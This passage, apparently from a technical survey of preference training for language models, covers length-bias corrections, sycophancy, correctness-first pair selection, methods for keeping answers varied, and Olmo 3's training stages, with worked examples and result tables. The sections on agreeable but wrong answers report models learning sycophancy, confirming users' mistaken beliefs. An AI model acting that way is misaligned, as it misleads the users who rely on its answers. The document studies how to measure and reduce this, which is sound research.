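The term is $+\theta$ when only the chosen response is long, $-\theta$ when only the rejected one is, and zero otherwise. $\theta$ is learned along with the model, and it settled at about 0.8 for the smaller model. At a margin of zero, a pair then has a weight of 0.31 if the longer response was chosen and 0.69 if the shorter one was, compared with 0.5 in DPO. This removed about half of the added length. The labels are not enough to determine how much of the preference for length is bias, because the judges would make the same choices if length had a real benefit as they would if they all shared a bias toward it.

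R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the loss, removed more of the increase, but the model's implicit rewards then tended to be higher for shorter responses. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), R-DPO shortened answers only a little in repeated rounds of DPO. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, produced longer answers than DPO in Ferrara and colleagues' tests but cut answers to two words in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment. A length correction evidently has to be tested on the data at hand.

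Length normalization, which SimPO uses, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.02, a 300-token response gains 6 in total and a 100-token response gains 2, but both gain 0.02 per token. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends length normalization as a direct answer to length bias. Normalization stops long responses from counting for more just because they have more tokens. It can't remove a preference that is in the data, and Geng and colleagues used a length-normalized loss in the experiment that produced 81 bold sections.

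### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

At its published strength, R-DPO cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and raised its use of Markdown to 70%, above the level after DPO. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general risk of penalizing one feature that correlates with high reward, because training can shift to another.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, with and without a length penalty, using four seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none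 came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it or overcorrecting. Such evidence would have to include measurements of other features of the trained model's own answers, such as confidence and agreement with the user.

Reward models can overcorrect for length bias as well. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

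### Agreeable but wrong answers

Agreement with the user is harder to correct than length, because agreeing can make an answer true or false. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that correlate with human preference labels and that reward models exploit. If a user states a mistaken belief, a judge who shares it may prefer the response that confirms it.

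Sycophantic agreement can also spread through pairs that seem unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the habit in the 7B version of Olmo 3 to its DPO stage, and links it to the teacher model behind the training responses. Training with six other losses that use both good and bad examples produced at least as much of it. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, although the same filtering worked against other unwanted behaviours. Changing the loss or filtering the data is therefore unlikely to be enough in such cases.

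### Correctness first, style among correct answers

When answers can be checked, a developer can decide correctness separately and let preferences rank only the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues did this in reinforcement learning, using their reward model trained only on comparisons between correct solutions. With $r_v$ as the verifier's verdict (1 or 0) and $q$ as the quality of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

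$$r = r_v\,(0.8 + 0.2\,q)$$

A wrong answer gets 0 however well it reads, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. Compared with using the verifier alone, this raised average maths scores by 2.0 to 3.8 points across three models, and scores on science and general reasoning by 2.1 to 3.9. Using the quality score to pick the best of 16 attempts by Qwen3-8B also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.7% to 64.0%, even though the reward model had never trained on a wrong answer. Good reasoning is thus not only a matter of style, so the same result can't be assumed for friendliness.

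The same ordering works for preference pairs. In this invented example, a user asks for confirmation that an $80 coat costs $65 after a 15% discount. The correct price is $68.

| Response | Price given | Tone | User's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $68 | friendly | 8 |
| B | $68 | curt | 3 |
| C | $65 | friendly | 9 |
| D | $65 | curt | 5 |

Pairing the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one would train the model to prefer C, a friendly wrong answer, to B, a curt correct one. Using all six possible pairs doesn't solve the problem, because three of them rank a wrong answer above a correct one (C over A, C over B and D over B), and only one ranks a correct answer above a wrong one (A over D).

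Under the correctness-first rule, A and B each beat C and D, which gives four pairs. The developer uses the user's ratings to rank the two correct answers, which adds a fifth pair, A over B. The developer leaves out the pair of C and D because both are wrong and preferring C would only reward its tone. In the table, a pair scores +1 on a feature if the chosen response is better, −1 if it is worse, and 0 if the two are equal.

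| Rule | Pairs | Total for correctness | Total for friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings, all pairs | 6 | −2 | +4 |
| Correctness first | 5 | +4 | +1 |
| Only A over C and A over B | 2 | +1 | +1 |

The last row uses matched pairs. A and C have the same tone but different prices, so the model learns correctness from that pair. It learns tone from A and B, which have the same price. B over C is also useful because it trains the model not to prefer a pleasant error. A over D is the least informative of the five pairs because the model could satisfy it by learning either correctness or tone.

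The rule depends on an accurate verifier, because a high rating cannot make up for the verifier rejecting a correct answer. As the model improves, it also gives no wrong answers to more of the prompts, and those prompts yield only pairs about style. A developer may therefore need to limit the number of style pairs, especially since training on conversation alone lowered maths accuracy in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

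## Experiments that try to keep answers varied

Preference training often makes a model's answers less varied, for reasons the theory partly explains. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing which responses they pair, changing the loss, or both. Their results depend partly on how they measured variety, because different measures can lead to different conclusions.

### Measures of variety

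The simplest measure is the share of answers that are distinct. If a model names a city 100 times and gives 30 different cities, it scores 30%. Repeats become more common as a model gives more answers, so scores are only comparable between models that gave about the same number of answers.

For longer text, researchers often turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between pairs of answers. This average can be higher for a set of answers with duplicates than for one where every answer is different. Suppose four answers lie on a line from 0 to 1. With two at each end, the average distance is 0.67, but with all four evenly spaced, it is 0.56. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained to maximise average distance mostly recommended two cities. A model trained with a score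 based on a determinant, which shrinks when answers duplicate each other, spread its recommendations more widely.

Embedding distance also counts nonsense as variety. Slocum and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until the text started to lose coherence. Embedding distance kept rising, but a judge model rated the content of the answers as less varied.

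For problems with checkable answers, many researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. It depends on accuracy as well as variety, since a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100%. But models that keep a small chance of success on hard problems have an advantage. With 128 attempts, a drop in $p$ from 50% to 40% barely changes pass@k, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% lifts it from 12% to 32%.

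All these measures need some test of quality, because random text is extremely varied but useless. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only distinct valid answers. The researchers gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs on every test input and returns something, and two programs count as the same if their outputs match. The score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32. A model that writes 8 valid programs, all different, scores 25%, while one that writes 28 valid programs, 14 of them distinct, scores 44% even though it repeats itself more.

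Shypula and colleagues found that released preference-tuned models gave more distinct valid programs than models with only SFT, but also more duplicates among the valid ones. Most of the gain in distinct programs came from models trained with reinforcement learning. DPO alone gave a clear gain in creative writing, but its gain on code was small enough to be due to chance.

### Choosing rare good answers and common bad ones

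*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the pairs are chosen. It samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them. A threshold $\rho$ is set as a percentage of the pool's score range. Responses within $\rho$ of the highest score form the top group, and those within $\rho$ of the lowest score form the bottom group. The chosen response is the rarest in the top group, and the rejected response is the most common in the bottom group.

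Rarity can be measured by how improbable a response is under the model, how unusual its words are, or how a judge model rates it. The invented pool below uses the model's probability. The prompt is a request for a one-word title for a story about the sea.

| Title | Quality score | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tides | 10 | 20% |
| Undertow | 8 | 2% |
| Saltwater | 7 | 6% |
| Horizon | 5 | 1% |
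| Ocean | 3 | 25% |
| Water | 2 | 8% |
| Wet | 0 | 0.5% |

With $\rho$ at 30%, the top group is Tides, Undertow and Saltwater, and the bottom group is Ocean, Water and Wet. DivPO pairs Undertow with Ocean. The usual method of pairing the best response with the worst would pair Tides with Wet, which teaches the model to prefer a title it already writes often to one it almost never writes. With $\rho$ at 50%, Horizon joins the top group and becomes the chosen response, so the model learns from a rarer but worse title.

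### Personas and stories

In their first test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format. Before this fine-tuning, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. A program checked only the format, so all valid answers had the same score, and DivPO paired rare valid personas with common valid ones. The researchers also added pairs of a random valid answer and a random invalid one to stop the format from deteriorating. Ordinary DPO trained only on valid–invalid pairs.

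The table shows averages across the three attributes for 10,000 answers from each model. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the number of distinct values among the 10,000 answers. In the DivPO rows, word frequency determines which personas count as rare.

| Training | Distinct values per valid answer | Valid answers | Distinct values in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | about 1,100 |
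| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | about 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | about 850 |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | about 4,400 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | about 5,400 |

Lanchantin and colleagues report that online DivPO gives 45.6% more diverse attributes than online DPO. This is a difference of 45.6 percentage points, and DivPO gave more than six times as many distinct values as DPO. A reward model scored the two about equally for quality.

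Offline DPO nearly doubled the number of distinct values counted over all answers. It appears to reduce variety in the first column, but that column does not account for the untrained model's invalid answers, which made up more than half of its output. Online DPO reduced variety by either count, even though its pairs never favoured one valid persona over another, which fits the earlier account of narrowing through training dynamics. Longer training may explain some of the difference between the two methods, because the online model that the researchers selected had trained for 400 steps and the offline one for 50.

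The persona task uses a single prompt for both training and testing. The second task asks the model to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title, with 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 others for testing. The table gives the number of distinct words in 16 answers, out of a possible 80, and how often a reward model rated the answers higher than the untrained model's.

| Training | Distinct words | Win rate |
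|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

At a threshold of 30%, DivPO's answers had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, but its win rate was 16 points lower, although the paper's abstract says that the method maintains similar win rates. At a threshold of 10%, the win rates were similar and DivPO's answers had about 10% more distinct words. DivPO's answers were better than the untrained model's at both thresholds, and at 30% they were also more varied.

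Much of the gain disappeared when the untrained model expanded the words into one-paragraph stories. Stories based on DivPO's words at the 30% setting had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, but their quality score was slightly lower.

Developers can also put variety inside a single response. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes each response a list of answers. The chosen list gives the same answer in several wordings, and the rejected list repeats itself. These pairs teach a model to vary its wording but not its approach.

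### Tests of Soft Preference Learning

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues that splits the KL penalty, uses the same pairs and changes only the loss. It weights the trained model's log-probabilities by $\alpha$ and the reference model's by $\beta$. When $\alpha = \beta$, the loss is ordinary DPO. A larger $\alpha$ acts like a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ on whole responses. Each response's probability under the ideal model is its probability under the ideal DPO model raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This keeps the responses in the same order of likelihood.

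Ordinary temperature works on one token at a time, so errors build up over a long answer. If a higher temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token answer contains some nonsense 87% of the time. Slocum and colleagues compared their method with DPO at higher temperatures on chat, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and nine combinations of a quality measure with a variety measure. Their method gave a better trade-off on all nine. On six it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens.

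They then tested the models on maths, with 128 attempts at each of 200 GSM8K and 200 MATH problems. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. The soft model has $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$, and the warmer DPO model has a temperature of 1.1.

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 | Warmer DPO, 128 | Soft, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
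| GSM8K, easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| MATH, easy | 22.5% | 18.0% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| MATH, medium | 5.4% | 3.4% | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% |
| MATH, hard | 0.9% | 0.8% | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% |

Keeping answers varied helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, but it hurt in nearly every other case. With a single attempt, the soft model solved about a third fewer medium problems. The best setting also differed between datasets. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ to 1.2 gave the best result on hard MATH problems, 31.9%, but the 43.1% it gave on hard GSM8K problems was worse than DPO's result. Hard problems are only part of each set of 200, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

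A simple change to sampling may work just as well. Min-p sampling drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, which allows higher temperatures without producing nonsense. When Slocum and colleagues added it to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

These models were trained on UltraFeedback's general preferences, not on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so the results show how a softer loss on judged preferences affects maths. The effect could differ with verifier labels, where no finite margin is best.

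Soft Preference Learning did less well in an outside test. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested it on conversation with two Llama models. Both models gave worse answers with it than without training, and the 8B model's answers were also less varied than with any other method compared.

### Losses that allow ties

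Two correct answers are in one sense tied, and DPO has no way to record that. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley–Terry model with two older models in which a comparison can end in a win, a loss or a tie. In the one by Rao and Kupper, the chance that the first response wins is

$$\sigma(\beta m - \log \nu)$$

The experiments use $\nu = 3$, so at a margin of zero each response wins 25% of the time and the remaining 50% of comparisons are ties. The loss on a tied pair is lowest at a margin of zero. Training on ties therefore preserves the reference model's odds between two good answers, but doesn't make them equally likely.

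The researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence, paired the best with the worst, and marked the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse. The new losses performed about as well as DPO without ties while staying closer to the reference model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also measured the scaled margin $\beta m$ on held-out ties. At beta 0.1, its standard deviation was 13.2 after ordinary DPO without ties and 1.3 after training with the Rao–Kupper loss. A value of 13 means near certainty that one of two almost equal translations is better, so ordinary DPO produces strong preferences that the quality scores don't support. They did not measure whether the new losses made the translations more varied.

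### Branching from the same moment

In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) change both the pairs and the loss. They train agents on tasks that usually have several solutions. For example, an agent shopping for a laptop charger can search by brand or filter by price.

To collect data, they take a successful run and return to as many as five points within it. At each point, a stronger model with 122 billion parameters proposes up to three other actions and plays each one out to the end. Every branch from that point, including the original, is then labeled a success or failure.

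Pairs of a success and a failure go into the ordinary DPO loss. Pairs of two successes get a target instead of a winner. Let $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model's split of probability among the successful branches alone. The target split $q$ is proportional to $q_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ usually at 0.5. For two successful branches $u$ and $v$, the best margin is then

$$m^* = (\gamma - 1)\,\log\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}$$

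Suppose the reference model takes action A 45% of the time and action B 5%, both lead to success, and the remaining actions fail. Among successes the split is 90–10, or odds of 9 to 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the odds become 3 to 1, so the target split is 75–25 and the best margin for A over B is −1.10. With $\gamma$ at 1 the target stays at 90–10, and with $\gamma$ at 0 it is 50–50. The loss rises if the margin moves away from its best value in either direction, so the odds between two correct options have a finite best value, which success–failure pairs alone cannot provide.

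Soft Preference Learning flattens odds in the same way, with $\beta/\alpha$ in place of $\gamma$, but Ko and colleagues flatten them only for branches that succeeded.

### Success and coverage in three simulated worlds

Ko and colleagues measure coverage as the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of all runs, including failures. Before counting, they remove differences that don't matter, such as turning left and then right. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs using four strategies, its coverage is 4/20, or 0.20. A second measure replaces the number of strategies with $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the strategies in bits. It is also 0.20 if the agent uses each strategy four times, but falls to 0.10 if it uses one strategy 13 times and the others once each.

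The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms), BabaIsAI (puzzles whose rules the player can change) and WebShop (buying a product that fits a description). Every method started from the same imitation-trained model and used the same branches. Each cell gives the success rate followed by coverage.

| Training | BabyAI | BabaIsAI | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
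| Imitation only (starting model) | 82%, 0.49 | 90%, 0.43 | 26%, 0.17 |
| DPO | 84%, 0.43 | 94%, 0.38 | 26%, 0.12 |
| DivPO, word frequency | 85%, 0.44 | 91%, 0.39 | 26%, 0.13 |
| DivPO, model probability | 89%, 0.44 | 93%, 0.43 | 26%, 0.12 |
| Ties, Rao–Kupper | 88%, 0.40 | 80%, 0.35 | 28%, 0.17 |
| Ties, Davidson | 86%, 0.43 | 77%, 0.38 | 16%, 0.13 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 92%, 0.52 | 99%, 0.47 | 36%, 0.22 |

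DPO raised success slightly on two of the three and lowered coverage on all of them. Direct Diversity Optimization had the highest success and coverage on all three, but compared with the starting model, its coverage grew roughly in line with its success. On BabaIsAI, the starting model and the Direct Diversity Optimization model both found about 0.48 distinct strategies per successful run, compared with 0.40 for DPO. Direct Diversity Optimization seems to have made the agent more reliable while preserving its existing variety.

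The WebShop result is the least certain. The success rates of 36% and 26% come from 50 shopping sessions, so the difference is five purchases (18 against 13), which could be chance. The coverage figures come from only three sessions, with 20 runs each.

The comparison also puts DivPO at a disadvantage because its rarity-based selection rule has few options here. Each branching point has at most four actions, whereas DivPO's original story task used 100 responses per prompt.

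Branching contributed much of the gain in success. When Ko and colleagues trained DPO on pairs from separately sampled runs instead, its success rate fell from 84% to 76% on BabyAI and from 94% to 78% on BabaIsAI. In those pairs, 79% of the comparisons fell in the first fifth of a run, because independent runs usually diverge there. The target split mattered more for coverage. With the same branches, replacing DPO's loss with their own raised coverage by 0.09 on both benchmarks.

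Training on failed branches also helped. Direct Diversity Optimization reached an average success rate of 96% on BabyAI and BabaIsAI, compared with 86% for the starting model. Continuing to imitate only the successful branches lowered the rate to 64% to 72%. Imitation trains the model on many actions after which a stronger model went on to succeed, but gives it no examples of actions to avoid.

Ko and colleagues also tried raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5. Averaged over the three benchmarks, coverage rose from 0.31 to 0.39 and success fell only from 68% to 67%, although they describe the change as gaining coverage at the expense of success. Their own method had coverage of 0.40 and 76% success, so its advantage over DPO at the higher temperature was almost entirely in success.

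### What each method changes and what it costs

| | DivPO | Soft Preference Learning | Direct Diversity Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | choice of pairs | loss | both |
| Cost in quality | lower win rates at settings that add much variety | fewer problems solved in one attempt | none measured in success |
| Tests with checkable results | format of personas | maths, after training on general preferences | success in three simulated worlds |
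| Extra requirements | a large pool of responses | none | a stronger model and restorable states |

Ko and colleagues' experiments with Direct Diversity Optimization provide the most relevant evidence for correct–incorrect pairs because they used outcome labels for training and measured success. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier point. A written maths solution meets this condition, since a model can continue from any step, but the researchers did not test maths or train any model larger than 4 billion parameters.

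DivPO's rule would also be easy to apply to maths. A developer would use the rarest correct solution as the chosen response and the most common wrong answer as the rejected one, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's most common mistakes should be among the rejected responses. But if the verifier checks only final answers, the chosen solution may be rare because it reached the right answer by luck through wrong reasoning.

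In reinforcement learning, developers can add variety to the reward. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, reward role-playing replies for winning comparisons and for being far from the average embedding of their group. They report about 30% more clusters of distinct replies. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that variety helps more as problems get harder and the search over answers gets more capable, which agrees with Slocum and colleagues' results on hard problems. On reasoning tasks, *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a moderate weight on variety worked best. With too much weight, training favoured varied solutions over correct ones.

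## What released models and fine-tuning services show

Most companies release only a finished model, so outsiders can't tell which training stage made its answers less varied. The Allen Institute for AI published copies of its open model Olmo 3 saved after every training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, stories and questions about values.

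Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning from the base model, which has had no fine-tuning.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers removed Think's reasoning and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

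| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's loss at SFT is a net figure because its developers started that stage from Think's SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the difference. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated Think's training responses, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.

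DPO then removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points, more than a third, but only 4 of Think's 38, about a tenth. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to Think having little left to lose. Instruct and Think did end at similar levels, which fits that explanation, but they also trained on different pairs, which may have contributed to the difference.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. DPO cut Instruct's variety by 63 points on CRUXEval, where a model predicts what a program will output, and by 53 points on summaries of news articles. On WildBench, a set of requests from real users, it cut variety by only 2 points. On GSM8K it raised variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

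Answers can also become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. On short stories, the embedding distance between answers fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so Think was telling similar stories in different words. A judge model still chose Think's stories over the base model's 97% of the time.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer approaches

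A model can lose variety by making fewer mistakes. If the base model gives ten different wrong answers to a problem and the trained model gives none, the trained model's answers are less varied but better.

To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all the answers to a prompt and once across only the correct ones. On GSM8K, from the base model to the final Instruct model, the distance fell by 0.094 across all answers and by 0.061 across correct answers, so about 65% of the loss remains when the wrong answers are left out.

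The table repeats this calculation for all six tasks and adds the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MBPP is a set of short Python tasks.

| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share that is real narrowing | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
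| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the loss of variety came from the trained model no longer writing broken programs. On IFEval, most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the maths tasks fell in between.

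The two sets of shares roughly agree except on MBPP, where the averages suggest much more narrowing than the reported 38%. A separate measure, the structural distance between correct programs, supports the higher figure. On MBPP it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

A weakness of these comparisons is that they count a problem only if the model solved it at least twice. The base model solves fewer problems, so its correct answers come from a smaller and probably easier set. By one of the paper's counts, it solved only about 23 of the 164 HumanEval problems (14%) in 16 attempts.

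The same measurements show what the DPO stage alone did to Instruct.

| Task | Accuracy, before and after DPO | Distance between correct answers, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73%, 77% | 0.098, 0.137 |
| MATH, algebra | 56%, 51% | 0.110, 0.067 |
| MATH, geometry | 26%, 23% | 0.140, 0.082 |
| MBPP | 32%, 33% | 0.098, 0.059 |
| HumanEval | 63%, 73% | 0.109, 0.095 |
| IFEval | 79%, 79% | 0.171, 0.155 |

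On both MATH tasks and MBPP, DPO brought correct answers about 40% closer together. Accuracy didn't rise, except by one point on MBPP, so removing errors can't explain the narrowing. On GSM8K, both accuracy and variety rose, so training on pairs doesn't always narrow correct answers. Think's correct answers on the two MATH tasks hardly changed during its own DPO stage.

### What voting gains from variety

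Majority voting, which grades the most common of several answers, can improve a score only if the answers differ. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's score from 56.0% to 80.4%. It raised the RL-Zero models' scores by 22 to 26 points, but Think's by only 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that voting adds almost nothing when the 16 answers are nearly identical.

Most of that contrast comes from Think's higher starting point. It gets 93% of the problems right in a single attempt, so voting could add at most 7 points. Its score after voting, 93.4%, is also far higher than the base model's.

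A comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On MATH algebra, the RL-Zero model trained on maths scored about 49%, and so did Think when the researchers made it answer without reasoning. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also about twice as far apart as Think's. This is better evidence that losing variety reduces the gain from voting, although Think had not been trained to answer without reasoning, which may have affected its votes in other ways.

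A similar pattern appears on HumanEval. Think solves more problems than Instruct in one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but given 16 attempts at each problem, Instruct solves more of them at least once (98.2% against 95.7%, a difference of about four problems).

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score. Karouzos and colleagues argue that a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it in most of its answers. But the base model's score fell by 1.4 points, Think's by 1.7 and Instruct's by only 0.1, so the fine-tuning stages are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

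Karouzos and colleagues also used the test without reasoning to check whether writing out reasoning is what makes Think's answers uniform. They report that variety did not recover on any task. That is true of maths, where the distance between answers to GSM8K was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. But for three kinds of summary, the distance roughly doubled without reasoning. The summaries also got worse, so the added variety may come largely from poor summaries.

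### Data, order and method changed together

Karouzos and colleagues studied models that others had built, so they could not change one part of the training at a time. They attribute the loss of variety mainly to the training data, but several other explanations also fit their results.

Every DPO model in the study had already been through SFT, and every Think and Instruct model went through DPO before reinforcement learning. A method's apparent effect may therefore depend on its place in the sequence. Think and Instruct differ in the breadth of their SFT data, but Instruct also had a second round of SFT, which removed the reasoning from its answers, and its DPO stage used more pairs and different kinds of pairs. Training each line's SFT model on the other line's pairs would show how much the pairs matter.

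The RL-Zero models' 93% doesn't prove that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also changed less in other respects. They score between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, close to the base model's 56%. During reinforcement learning, Instruct's GSM8K accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, and its variety fell by 37% of the base model's level. The controlled experiments in the earlier sections are a better guide to what each method does, although they used smaller datasets and usually a single training stage.

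### Pairs made from a strong and a weak model

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 preference pairs for the Think models. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. Both kinds of response include the model's reasoning. The method comes from Geng and colleagues, who used two models much closer in size.

The developers did not use correctness to decide which response was preferred. They filtered the chosen responses for irrelevant topics and for claims that another company made the model. They did not filter the rejected responses because they thought an incorrect one might give a useful contrast. If both models solved an easy problem, the pair contained two correct solutions, with one preferred over the other. Maths and code make up about 21% of the prompts, and instructions with precise constraints another 11%, so a verifier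 could have checked roughly a third of the data.

The developers had filtered their SFT data more strictly. For one large set of Python problems, they kept only programs that passed generated tests, and for instructions with precise constraints, they kept only responses that met those constraints.

They turned to pairs because further SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses made the model worse, but the same responses were useful when paired with much weaker ones. The benefit may depend on the model being trained. In a test on a small Qwen2 model, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that pairs from the same two Qwen3 models raised the average of seven benchmarks by only 0.17 points, compared with 3.18 for an older, more mixed preference dataset.

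For Instruct, Karouzos and colleagues count about 260,000 pairs. The developers reused the Think prompts with reasoning switched off, then added longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. According to *Olmo 3*, the judged pairs and the strong-over-weak pairs brought complementary gains. Judged pairs were less suitable for Think because a judge needs responses from many different models to choose between, and few open models that showed their reasoning were available.

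LLM-jp-4 and Tülu 3 (an earlier set of models from the institute that made Olmo 3) were fine-tuned on responses ranked by a judge model's scores. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, was trained more like Olmo 3 Think, on pairs of responses from models of different reasoning ability.

In all these recipes, the ranking comes mainly from a judge's score or the relative strength of two models. The pairs of verified correct and incorrect answers that many researchers study are therefore not the usual training data in these models' preference stage.

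### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Olmo 3 uses verifiers mainly in the stage after DPO. For this stage, the developers collected about 100,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs score the answers that can be checked, and a judge model scores the rest. Training uses a modified GRPO that, like DAPO, drops any group of answers with identical scores.

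The developers report scores, averaged over three runs, for the 7-billion-parameter Think model after each stage. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
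| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

DPO raised the average by 2.2 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 2.8. Over half of the reinforcement learning gain came from the two instruction benchmarks, where DPO had slightly lowered the scores. On the other 15 benchmarks, DPO added 2.7 points on average and reinforcement learning added 1.4. Pairs chosen without a correctness check can thus improve results on hard maths and code.

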